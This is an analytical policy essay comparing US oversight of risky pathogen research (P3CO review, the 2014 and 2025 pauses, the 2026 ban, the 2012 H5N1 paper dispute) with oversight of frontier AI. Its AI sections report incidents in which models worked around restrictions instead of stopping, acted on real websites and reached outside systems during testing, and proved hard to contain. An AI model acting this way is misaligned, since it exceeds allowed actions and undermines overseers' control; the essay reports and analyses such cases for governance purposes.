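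HHS found that no safer method would have answered the same questions equally well. It asked for changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIH made those changes conditions of the grants. ASPR does not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot judge how much safer they made the work.

Even less is public about the two rejections, because HHS does not release information about proposals that NIH did not fund. This protects the scientists who proposed the work and may keep a dangerous idea from spreading, but the public learns least about the cases in which review made the most difference. The public record also does not show whether anyone later did the rejected work with other money.

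### Why so few?

NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects on listed agents each year, which comes to 1,300 to 1,950 over the six and a half years counted. The four referrals are 0.2 to 0.3 percent of that total.

The percentage is only rough, because the two figures cover different research. A five-year grant may appear in the yearly counts five times, but NIH would normally refer it once. If every grant lasted five years, the share would be 1.0 to 1.5 percent. Much of the counted work, such as a study of a toxin, could never produce a pandemic pathogen. But P3CO also applied to viruses that are not on the list, including coronaviruses. The count also includes only work that NIH supported, so it omits the proposal NIH refused in 2024.

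Perhaps few projects were referred because few qualified. The definition required a pathogen that would both spread widely and cause severe disease, and few scientists worked on making one. Only 39 signed the 2012 pause on H5N1 transmission research, and the government then stopped funding most such work for three years. But Epstein reports that the low number of referrals surprised people who had helped write the policy. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey, in which 63 biosafety professionals reported that their institutions did research that might generate these pathogens.

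NIH may instead have read the trigger narrowly. GAO concluded in 2023 that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should, because HHS had no standard for "reasonably anticipated." The outcomes also fit this explanation. HHS objected to the ePPP part of both proposals that were new after the pause. If NIH had freely referred doubtful cases, HHS would have found some of them acceptable. But two cases are far too few to settle the question, and NIH's infectious disease institute had told its staff to lean toward referral.

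Researchers may also have redesigned or dropped their proposals before review. They had seen colleagues wait years for permission, and the 2019 case showed that a project could get money fairly quickly without its most dangerous part. If so, P3CO prevented more than its four files show, but it would also have discouraged some useful research, and some of the abandoned work may have continued with private or foreign money.

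An outside panel could reread a sample of funded projects and count how many met the definition. That would help distinguish a shortage of such work from a narrow reading of the rule. Deterrence is harder to measure because there is no record of proposals that scientists decided not to write, so someone would have to interview scientists and the NIH staff who advise them before they apply. For now, the narrow reading has the best documentary support, since GAO identified a gap in the rule. It is unknown how many proposals, if any, went through that gap.

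### What GAO asked HHS to fix

GAO made three recommendations in January 2023. The first two were that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and tell researchers, Congress and the public more about the review, including who took part, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria. The third concerned the separate rules for laboratories that hold listed pathogens. GAO wanted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to assess the limits on waiving those rules in an emergency and, if necessary, seek new powers.

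The agency asked for the powers in June 2023, and GAO closed that recommendation as implemented. The two recommendations about P3CO were still open in December 2025, nearly three years after GAO made them, and HHS had neither agreed nor disagreed with either. Leaving recommendations open was unusual, since HHS and other departments had carried out 49 of the 58 on pathogen research that GAO counted over the previous decade. In July 2026 the government replaced P3CO. The new policy promises more openness, but the secrecy that GAO had criticized could easily carry over to the new system.

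### The 2026 review body

That policy bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and creates an independent third-party body to review proposals that come close to DGOF. The *Washington Update* of FASEB, a federation of biology societies, describes a single body serving all federal agencies, whereas P3CO left each department to build its own.

The investigator first signs an attestation about whether the proposal might be DGOF research, and an official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate. If the answer is "possibly," the investigator and the institution's review committee prepare a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for keeping the project out of the banned category. The funding agency sends these to the review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. In a declared emergency, or for work critical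 to national security, officials can ask for a decision within 30 days.

The new body decides a narrower question than the P3CO group did. Under P3CO, HHS could approve a dangerous enhancement if the case for it was strong enough. The new reviewers decide whether a project belongs to the banned category, and if it does, no safeguards can make it allowable. They consider benefits only in making that decision.

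The most useful change may be the power to check proposals that nobody flagged. Under P3CO, a project that NIH failed to refer never reached HHS. The new body may randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. If agencies received a hypothetical 10,000 of them, the body could audit up to 2,500 a year, or about ten every working day, though a small staff would manage far fewer. Even at the full 25 percent, a scientist who gave false answers on three proposals would have about a 42 percent chance of avoiding any audit of them.

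The penalties are heavy enough that even a modest chance of an audit matters. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for more life-science money for up to five years. One scientist's violation may count against the employer. Award terms must also make compliance a condition that matters to payment under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money obtained dishonestly. Most research universities could not survive five years without this funding in anything like their present form, so they have a strong reason to report doubtful cases. But agencies may be reluctant to impose the full penalty for the same reason.

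It is still unclear how independent the body will be. The policy requires it to provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations, but does not specify whether the names will be public. ASPR plans to run the body through a federally funded research and development center, which works mainly for the government but operates outside it. However, the funding agencies must establish the body, and it makes its recommendations to them. Reason (2025) reported that biosafety advocates prefer independent public oversight outside the department that funds the research, which would need an act of Congress. Members of both houses introduced bills for an independent board in March 2025.

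Agencies had until October 18, 2026, to set up the body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions, though another passage in the policy gives them 180 days for the guidance, which would run to January 16, 2027. The body does not appear to be operating. In early December, ASPR was still promising details "at a later date" and had posted no reviews. NIH's guidance does not seem to be out either. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy under future changes in *Immediate*, its running list of rule changes for researchers, and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The list already included NIH notices from mid-November. Another agency may have issued guidance that a medical school had less reason to mention.

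The delay affects scientists because the projects NIH has on hold cannot move forward until both the guidance and the review body exist.

### Outside testers for AI models

AI companies that want outside review usually arrange it themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, works by agreement with developers, as do the government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American testers examine major new models before release.

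These arrangements can find things that a company misses. British government testers, for example, reported a Claude incident separate from the four break-ins Anthropic analyzed in September 2026. But voluntary testing has the same weakness as P3CO's referral step. The developer decides which version of a model outsiders see and how long they have it. It can also release the model regardless of what they find, whereas NIH could not fund a project that HHS had rejected.

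Testers also need people inside the company who will answer their questions. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

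The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company has good reason to control who sends out details of an unreleased model, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to keep an evaluator informed. But if the company alone decides which contacts are proper, its staff may share less than an evaluator needs. Under the biology rules, by contrast, an investigator whose work unexpectedly looks like DGOF research must tell the federal funding agency within 24 hours and does not need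 the employer's permission.

California's SB 53 protects AI safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. That list does not include a private evaluator such as METR.

### What the law now requires

| Law | From | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports to the state within 15 days |
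| EU AI Act, enforcement powers | August 2026 | The European Commission may evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The two laws in California and New York mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how far they used outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can say so and still comply. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see from internal use of their models, which gives officials some view of systems that no outsider has tested. In New York, fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is 0.2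 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and much less for the largest.

The European Commission has far more power. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a developer cannot always choose who evaluates its model.

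Its first test may come soon. Reuters says Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed break-ins during testing. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, Europe's strongest powers apply only after the stage at which these accidents happened, whereas P3CO review, despite its many faults, took place before the experiment.

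Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit cannot replace review before release, since an auditor who came to Anthropic once a year could have found all three of its 2026 Fable models already in use. The auditor could still check whether the company had run the tests it promised and reported the bad results as well as the good ones. To do this, the auditor would need to choose which records to examine, because a company that chose them could leave out the tests that went badly. The new biology reviewers have a similar power, as they may pick negative attestations at random.

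## Pausing and banning work

Reviewers look at projects one at a time, and the rules they need may not exist yet when an accident or a worrying result appears. Stopping a whole category of work is faster. Four times since 2012, scientists or the US government have stopped research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The first three stops were meant to be temporary, but all of them lasted far longer than planned.

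### The researchers' own moratorium

In January 2012, the leaders of the two laboratories that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets agreed, with 37 colleagues, to stop such work for 60 days. According to Epstein, the agreement covered any research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments on the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. The signatories defended their studies as safe and important, but said the public debate warranted a pause.

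The moratorium was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In December 2012, NIH discussed draft funding rules with flu researchers from around the world, and the next month the signatories declared it over. Three of the leading researchers had argued that some countries had met the conditions for restarting and that others were close. HHS issued the US rules in February 2013, and every later US review policy for this research followed the same structure.

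A voluntary stop was possible because the field was small. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on the federal advisory board, estimated in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do gain-of-function research of concern, with a handful in the United States. Thirty-nine signatories could therefore include much of the field, even Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands, which US officials could influence only through its American grants. But the agreement had no penalties, applied only to those who signed it, and left them to decide when it would end.

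### The laboratory lapses of 2014

The second stop followed a series of accidents at government laboratories. In June 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have come into contact with live anthrax. On July 1, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus. Soon afterwards, news broke that CDC had accidentally shipped the dangerous H5N1 flu virus in contaminated cultures of a milder bird flu.

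None of these incidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they showed that even leading laboratories could lose track of what was in their freezers and test tubes. That month a group of scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both H5N1 laboratories, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely, and that its risks and benefits were difficult to analyze because its results were often unexpected. Hundreds of scientists signed each statement.

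On October 17 the White House sided mostly with the first group. The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for research reasonably anticipated to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Better inventories and checks on inactivated samples would have done more than the pause to prevent that summer's accidents, and the government ordered separate safety reviews to address them. The case for the pause was that the same mistakes would be much more dangerous with a virus that spread easily among people.

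### How the 2014 pause worked

The pause applied to particular experiments, not whole laboratories. In a Q&A that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped affected contract work, while scientists with existing grants would pause voluntarily. Computer modeling and work on isolated genes could continue, as could tests of natural viruses unless the tests were expected to make the viruses more dangerous. NIH had at first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. In *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, Shea (2014) put them at 14 or more institutions and noted that they were few compared with the 1,008 grants that NIH's infectious disease institute alone had issued in fiscal year 2013.

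NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) told agency staff to consider whether scientists could switch to experiments outside the pause. Scientists on the two bird flu projects that later went through P3CO made that switch. This probably made the pause easier to tolerate, because scientists who could still pay their lab staff had less reason to look for another funder or move to another country.

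The head of a funding agency could also grant a waiver by stating in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security." Epstein points out that, because of the word "urgently," necessary research that could wait for the new policy did not qualify. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said it had affected 21 projects under way, 10 of which had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. All 10 concerned flu or MERS. It is unclear from the totals alone whether nearly half of the projects were urgent, which would mean the pause had caught some of the research the country most needed, or whether officials were generous with waivers.

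Some of the early stop orders went too far. KBIA (2014) reported that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told the federal advisory board that her order covered surveillance of flu viruses already circulating. The November document said such surveillance should continue. Matthew Frieman, who studied MERS, complained that the pause came just as new cases were appearing. Scientists still had no small-animal model of the disease, and Gryphon Scientific later concluded that some of the coronavirus experiments in question were essential for creating one. Christopher Brooke, a virologist in Illinois, told Undark that NIH had held up a grant for a few months even though the work involved a low-risk strain of flu.

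The government had planned six months of deliberation and three months to write a policy, but the pause lasted 38 months. Gryphon's risk study arrived in April 2016, a year and a half into the pause, and the advisory board finished its recommendations the following month. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and HHS took most of that year to turn it into P3CO. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on December 19.

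The pause thus produced the most detailed risk study of this research and a permanent review process, which might not have happened if the experiments had continued. It is less clear whether the process was ready. Tom Inglesby, who had helped make the early risk estimates, said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that he would have liked to see it working before the pause ended. His caution was reasonable, given how few proposals later reached P3CO.

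### The 2025 suspension

President Trump's Executive Order 14292, signed on May 5, 2025, started the third stop. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would no longer accept applications for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. In June it ended support for such research in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspended other projects that might qualify as DGOF.

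The suspensions extended far beyond pandemic flu. Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist organization that works on tuberculosis (TB), HIV and hepatitis C, cited reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post* that more than 40 awards had been suspended. It counted at least 22 TB awards among them, or about half. A letter from NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards that the agency might suspend.

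NIH confirmed in a statement, which appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that could meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, then removed those they judged not to meet it. NIH called that judgment inappropriate, and Memoli ordered a temporary pause for the full list, including the projects staff had removed. Citing the *Washington Post*, Treatment Action Group said this added nearly a dozen TB studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe.

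Stopping all work that might be dangerous and then sorting out which projects can continue can make sense if the sorting is quick, but in this case it was slow. The executive order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the White House took more than 14 months, and the suspension stayed in force even after the policy was released. A project suspended in June 2025 and not released since would have been on hold for almost a year and a half by early December 2026.

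Most of the TB studies looked for the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, according to Treatment Action Group. Some aimed to weaken it. NIH had flagged 12 of the studies because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment, one of the outcomes in the executive order. Treatment Action Group campaigns for TB research, so it has an interest in restoring these grants, but its main argument is sound. TB already kills more than a million people a year and resistant strains are circulating, so an escape would add much less to the world's danger than a new flu virus with no natural equivalent, though a drug-resistant strain can harm a laboratory worker. The order's definition did not make that distinction, though the institute's staff apparently tried to.

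The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time that Marc Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules for more than a decade, welcomed the order with reservations, and that several other experts found its wording vague and too broad.

### The 2026 ban

The July 2026 policy turned the suspension into a ban with no end date, although the White House must review the policy at least every four years. Unlike the 2014 pause, it includes no waiver for DGOF research, even in an emergency.

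The policy's supporters argue that some experiments are too dangerous to be worth doing. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that could significantly endanger American lives. HHS's *Joint Statement on the United States Government Policy* says scientific progress must never compromise public safety.

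Another argument for a ban is that the old reviews could take so long that approval would have been useless. One scientist told Undark about a proposal to study why certain mutations helped a weakened coronavirus spread. The team applied in February 2022 and spent hundreds of hours on the special review. In July 2024 it learned that the committee had rejected the project, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so much time. Under a clear prohibition, the team would have known in 2022 to work on something else.

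A prohibition saves that time only if scientists can tell what it covers. The U.S. government's official summary describes the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Lipsitch disagreed in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), saying that officials could apply it too permissively, too restrictively, or anywhere in between. Lipsitch wants strict controls, so his criticism is more serious than the same one from a virologist with a grant at stake. It also fits the policy's text, which doesn't define its test of "substantial risk."

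Other critics expect the policy to be too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy defined its categories so broadly that shutting down the research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and better training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told SEJ's source that the policy seemed intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. In Infection Control Today, the infection prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. It could fill the gap that GAO had found in P3CO's referrals.

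| Stop | Who called it | Planned length | Actual length | What it stopped | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 moratorium | The researchers | 60 days | About a year | The signatories' work on making H5N1 more transmissible | HHS review of H5N1 proposals |
| 2014 pause | White House | Less than a year | 38 months | 21 projects by NIH's final count, 10 of them later exempt | P3CO |
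| 2025 suspension | President | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | About a year and a half so far | More than 40 awards | The 2026 ban, once agencies have put it into practice |
| 2026 ban | White House | No end date | | All federally funded DGOF research | |

The three temporary stops, or the policies they were waiting for, took at least three times as long as planned. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but anyone who proposes a six-month pause should say what will happen if the policy it is waiting for takes two years.

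### Where the work could go

A month into the 2014 pause, Shea wrote that its possible drawbacks included delayed results, scientists leaving the field, and research moving to countries with fewer restrictions. No study has isolated the effect of the pause on where gain-of-function research took place. Doing so would be hard because the pause affected only about 20 projects in a dozen or so laboratories, too few for reliable statistics, and because new outbreaks of MERS and bird flu were also changing what virologists wanted to study during those years. Interviewing the scientists on the affected projects would probably be more informative than counting papers.

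*Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022 that involved giving pathogens new abilities or removing existing ones. The report used machine learning and expert review to find them. About half had no author with a US affiliation, so a US rule could apply to that work only where US money funded it.

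Most of those papers have little to do with pandemics, since more studies weakened a pathogen than strengthened one. Imperiale's estimate is more relevant to the most dangerous work. If five of 12 equally risky laboratories were American (assuming "a handful" means five), a ban that stopped all five would cut the world's accident risk from this work by at most 42 percent, and by less if some of the work moved abroad. The reduction would be larger if the ban also stopped foreign laboratories that depend on US grants.

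Fouchier's was one such laboratory. When the pause ended in 2017, he hoped to resubmit bird flu proposals that were approved before the pause and then put on hold, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. He still wanted American money for those studies more than three years after losing access to it, so they had apparently not found another funder. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other H5N1 laboratory, told CIDRAP that his team had been using a system without live virus to study how bird flu adapts to mammals, and that he now planned to propose follow-up work that the pause had ruled out. The pause seems to have delayed the work or made it safer in both cases, and neither scientist described moving it elsewhere.

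Later accounts describe scientists abandoning work more often than moving it abroad. In a 2023 *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald republished, nearly two dozen virologists said researchers were retreating from sensitive experiments. Some scientists said the delays were driving research to countries with weaker safety practices, but the article did not identify a project that had moved.

Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University proposed giving ferrets a mutated form of H7N9 bird flu. He said the P3CO panel was satisfied in early 2020 apart from a few clarifications. However, ASPR's record lists the third case the panel reviewed, which the article says was Sutton's, as not acceptable as proposed. NIH then declined to fund the study, and Sutton recalled an official mentioning the controversy over such work. In 2021, NIH funded a version that used a weakened virus in laboratory dishes.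 Sutton considered this version safer but less informative, and he has since stopped proposing gain-of-function experiments.

Stopping a project can also make other work less safe. In 2023 the US Agency for International Development canceled a $125 million program to collect animal viruses in several countries, after two Republican senators demanded that it end. The program did not include gain-of-function research. After the cancellation, a Peruvian microbiologist who had expected to take part had to dismiss four scientists and shelve plans for safety cabinets and better ventilation. If such laboratories find other funding to study dangerous viruses, they may do that work without those protections.

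### What happened to stem cells

Human embryonic stem cell research allows a closer look at displacement. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding of this research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, just as the 2026 ban leaves privately funded pathogen research legal.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to estimate the policy's effect. They counted later research that built on important early papers in the field, in the United States and abroad, before and after the policy, and did the same for papers in an area of biology that the policy did not affect. If American stem cell research fell behind by both comparisons, the policy was the most likely cause. They found that US output was 35 to 40 percent lower than they would have expected without the restriction.

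Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and then it shrank. Scientists at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners drove the recovery. The share of stopped work that reappears elsewhere may therefore grow over time, as scientists find new money and collaborators. Someone judging the policy in 2003 would have thought it much more effective than someone judging it a few years later.

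Pathogen research probably moves less easily to other funders. Many Americans disagreed with opponents of stem cell research, who objected to destroying embryos, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for it. Few donors would want to pay for making bird flu more contagious, and there is no obvious product to sell. The work also needs expensive high-containment laboratories. A university that quietly switched to private money would still face the 2026 policy's reporting duty and penalties.

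The resemblance is stronger for foreign partners. An American virologist could leave the riskiest step to a colleague abroad and help analyze the results. The 2026 policy requires scientists to disclose their foreign collaborators, but it cannot stop another government from paying for the experiment.

### What happened to the people

A stop can also push people out of research, even if no project moves. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines ordinary delays in renewing the R01, NIH's most common research grant, which usually lasts four or five years. It covers only grants that NIH did renew between 2005 and 2018, more than a fifth of which still had a funding gap of over 30 days. The paper uses tax, census and university payroll records to compare the staff of the affected laboratories with the staff of similar laboratories that had no gap.

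In laboratories with a single R01, a funding interruption raised the chance that a staff member was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, an increase of almost 40 percent. About half of that increase seems to come from people who left the country for good. The effect was twice as large, at 6.1 points, for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. There was no change in laboratories with more than one R01, presumably because they could pay people from another grant. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that a brief pause can be nearly as harmful to a small laboratory as a long one.

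For every 100 people in single-grant laboratories, an interruption pushed about three out of American jobs, of whom one or two went abroad. The great majority of those who left published less than before, and most seem to have given up their research rather than rebuilt it elsewhere. This eases the concern that interruptions will move research elsewhere, but it also means that fewer people with those skills may be available when they are needed, for example to develop a vaccine in an emergency.

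The study covered all kinds of biomedical research, and money eventually arrived in every case, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of a safety pause. The 2014 pause probably did less harm of this kind, because NIH let some laboratories keep their grants and spend the money on other work. The 2025 suspension was more like the funding gaps in the study, because NIH suspended awards for TB laboratories, some of which may have had no other grant. Nobody has yet published figures on what happened to those laboratories' staff.

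### Calls to pause AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter asked laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. More than 30,000 people signed it.

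No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May, Google said it was training its Gemini model. In July, Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company. The letter's request is now out of date, since anyone can download models far stronger than GPT-4. The letter differed from the 2012 moratorium mainly in that most of its signatories were asking others to stop, whereas the H5N1 signatories were promising to stop their own experiments.

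By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Neither response commits the company to a pause. The employees who want one cannot order it, whereas the H5N1 signatories included the people who ran the laboratories.

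Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent customers from misusing them, but it would do little about accidents. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached outside systems during testing that year, and Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The equivalent in biology would be to make a dangerous virus and not publish the paper. The 2014 pause went further by stopping the experiments.

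### A narrower stop at Anthropic

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it called the impact of these actions minimal.

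Anthropic's suspension of evaluations, like the 2014 pause, was a response to accidents, but it fits its cause better. Anthropic removed the connection that had let the tests reach real websites. This did not hurt customers or help rivals, so the company had little commercial reason to resume too early. However, the suspension did not cover internal use, where some of the unintended actions happened. It may also make the tests less informative, because a model may behave differently in an imitation of the internet than on the live internet, where customers will use it. Testers will need realistic copies of websites and will have to check that the copies have no connection to the real ones.

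### Who could stop an AI company?

The US government could pause gain-of-function research quickly because HHS funded most of it. NIH could reach nearly all the affected American projects with a few letters, without new legislation. Frontier AI is privately financed, so a government would need legal authority over private work to stop a training run. Even the European Commission's power to restrict sales might not prevent a company from training a model elsewhere.

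There are few enough leading AI companies that they could agree to a voluntary pause, much as the flu researchers did. However, they have less incentive to do so. A virologist who paused in 2012 lost time, but the main competitors had paused too and nobody had customers to lose. If an AI company pauses alone, its users may switch to a rival with an equally capable model, in which case almost all the risk moves with them. If every leading company paused, people seeking dangerous help would have to use weaker models, at least until open-weight developers, who are only months behind, caught up.

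A joint pause would therefore gain months, and its value would depend on how people used them. After the 2014 pause began, the government waited a year and a half for its main risk study. AI companies would not have that long, so before pausing they would need to decide which tests to run and which safeguards to build.

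## Withholding research papers and model weights

Once a laboratory has a dangerous result or a company has a capable model, a pause cannot help, and people can only decide how much to release, when, and to whom. In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers asked two journals to omit parts of two bird flu papers, but they dropped the request about three months later. Companies with the most capable AI models face a similar decision about weights. Most keep them private, but other developers release the weights of models that are about as capable within months.

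### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, a few hundred people were known to have caught H5N1 bird flu, most of them probably from infected birds, and more than half had died. The virus did not spread between people, and scientists wanted to know whether it could begin to do so. Two teams altered it until it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent one to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read both drafts.

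| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | Fouchier describes the main result at a flu conference in Malta |
| December 2011 | The board advises both journals to publish only after removing some details |
| January 2012 | Flu researchers begin their voluntary moratorium |
| February 2012 | A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva favors full publication after a delay |
| March 2012 | The board reverses its advice |
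| April 2012 | The Dutch government grants Fouchier an export license |
| May 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper in full |
| June 2012 | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper in full |

In December the board wanted the papers to report their main findings but omit "certain details that could enable the direct misuse of the research" (quoted in Epstein). The journals were willing to consider this if the US government could find a way to send the missing details to scientists and health officials who had a good reason to see them.

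When the board met again in March, it reviewed revised versions of both papers and voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, whereas early reports had suggested the virus was far more lethal. The board had also heard more about how the details might help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. Because the board had new information, its reversal does not mean that members thought such results were always safe to publish.

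### Why redaction failed

The board was only advisory, and Epstein notes that it had no legal authority to control publication or require changes. Since 1985, US policy has been to classify whatever has to stay secret and leave unclassified basic research unrestricted. Classification works best when it begins before the research does. One of these papers came from a Dutch laboratory and the other was with a British journal, and by late 2011 scientists on several continents knew roughly what both said.

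Fouchier had already told a conference in September that the virus could spread between ferrets. For another flu laboratory, that was probably the most useful fact, because it showed that the experiment could succeed. Colleagues and journal reviewers had also seen drafts. Cutting details before publication could still have slowed a less skilled reader, but it could not make the work secret again.

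The plan also required a way to share the withheld details with approved recipients, and nobody managed to build one. Someone would have had to decide who qualified. The health agencies with the most urgent need were in countries where H5N1 was infecting people, such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, and Fouchier's team had started from an Indonesian virus. Limiting the details to a few recipients would have excluded many of the people who watch for outbreaks, but the details would probably have leaked if all of those people had received them. The WHO meeting concluded that no workable system could be ready soon.

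US law made it harder to set up a channel for sharing details withheld from publication. Export rules exempt research results that scientists have published or intend to publish, so sending the withheld details abroad might have required a license. Copies held by a federal agency might also have been subject to freedom-of-information requests.

The Dutch government did have a legal power, and used it. It told Fouchier that sending the revised paper to *Science*, an American journal, would be an export of sensitive technology under EU rules and required a license. Fouchier thought the exemption for basic scientific research covered the paper, but he applied for a license under protest. The government granted it in late April, after the US board had changed its mind. The requirement therefore delayed the paper by a few weeks at most and removed nothing from it. Refusing the license could have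 blocked legal publication in *Science*, so the Dutch had a stronger power than the Americans but chose not to use it to block the paper. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that Fouchier had needed the license. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed one.

US policy then moved the decision to the funding stage. Rules that HHS issued in February 2013 for some H5N1 proposals allowed funding only if scientists expected to share the results broadly. Under this rule, the government should not fund research whose results would be too dangerous to share. This avoids the problems of redaction, but only for results that reviewers can foresee.

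### A toxin sequence that stayed private

Withholding went more smoothly in October 2013. Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism made what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. Existing antitoxins did not appear to work against it. After consulting several federal agencies, they published their findings without the toxin's genetic sequence, which they planned to withhold until a treatment was available.

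This case avoided most of the obstacles that prevented redaction in 2012. The scientists wanted to withhold the sequence, the journal agreed, few people had seen the data, and there was a clear condition for ending the secrecy.

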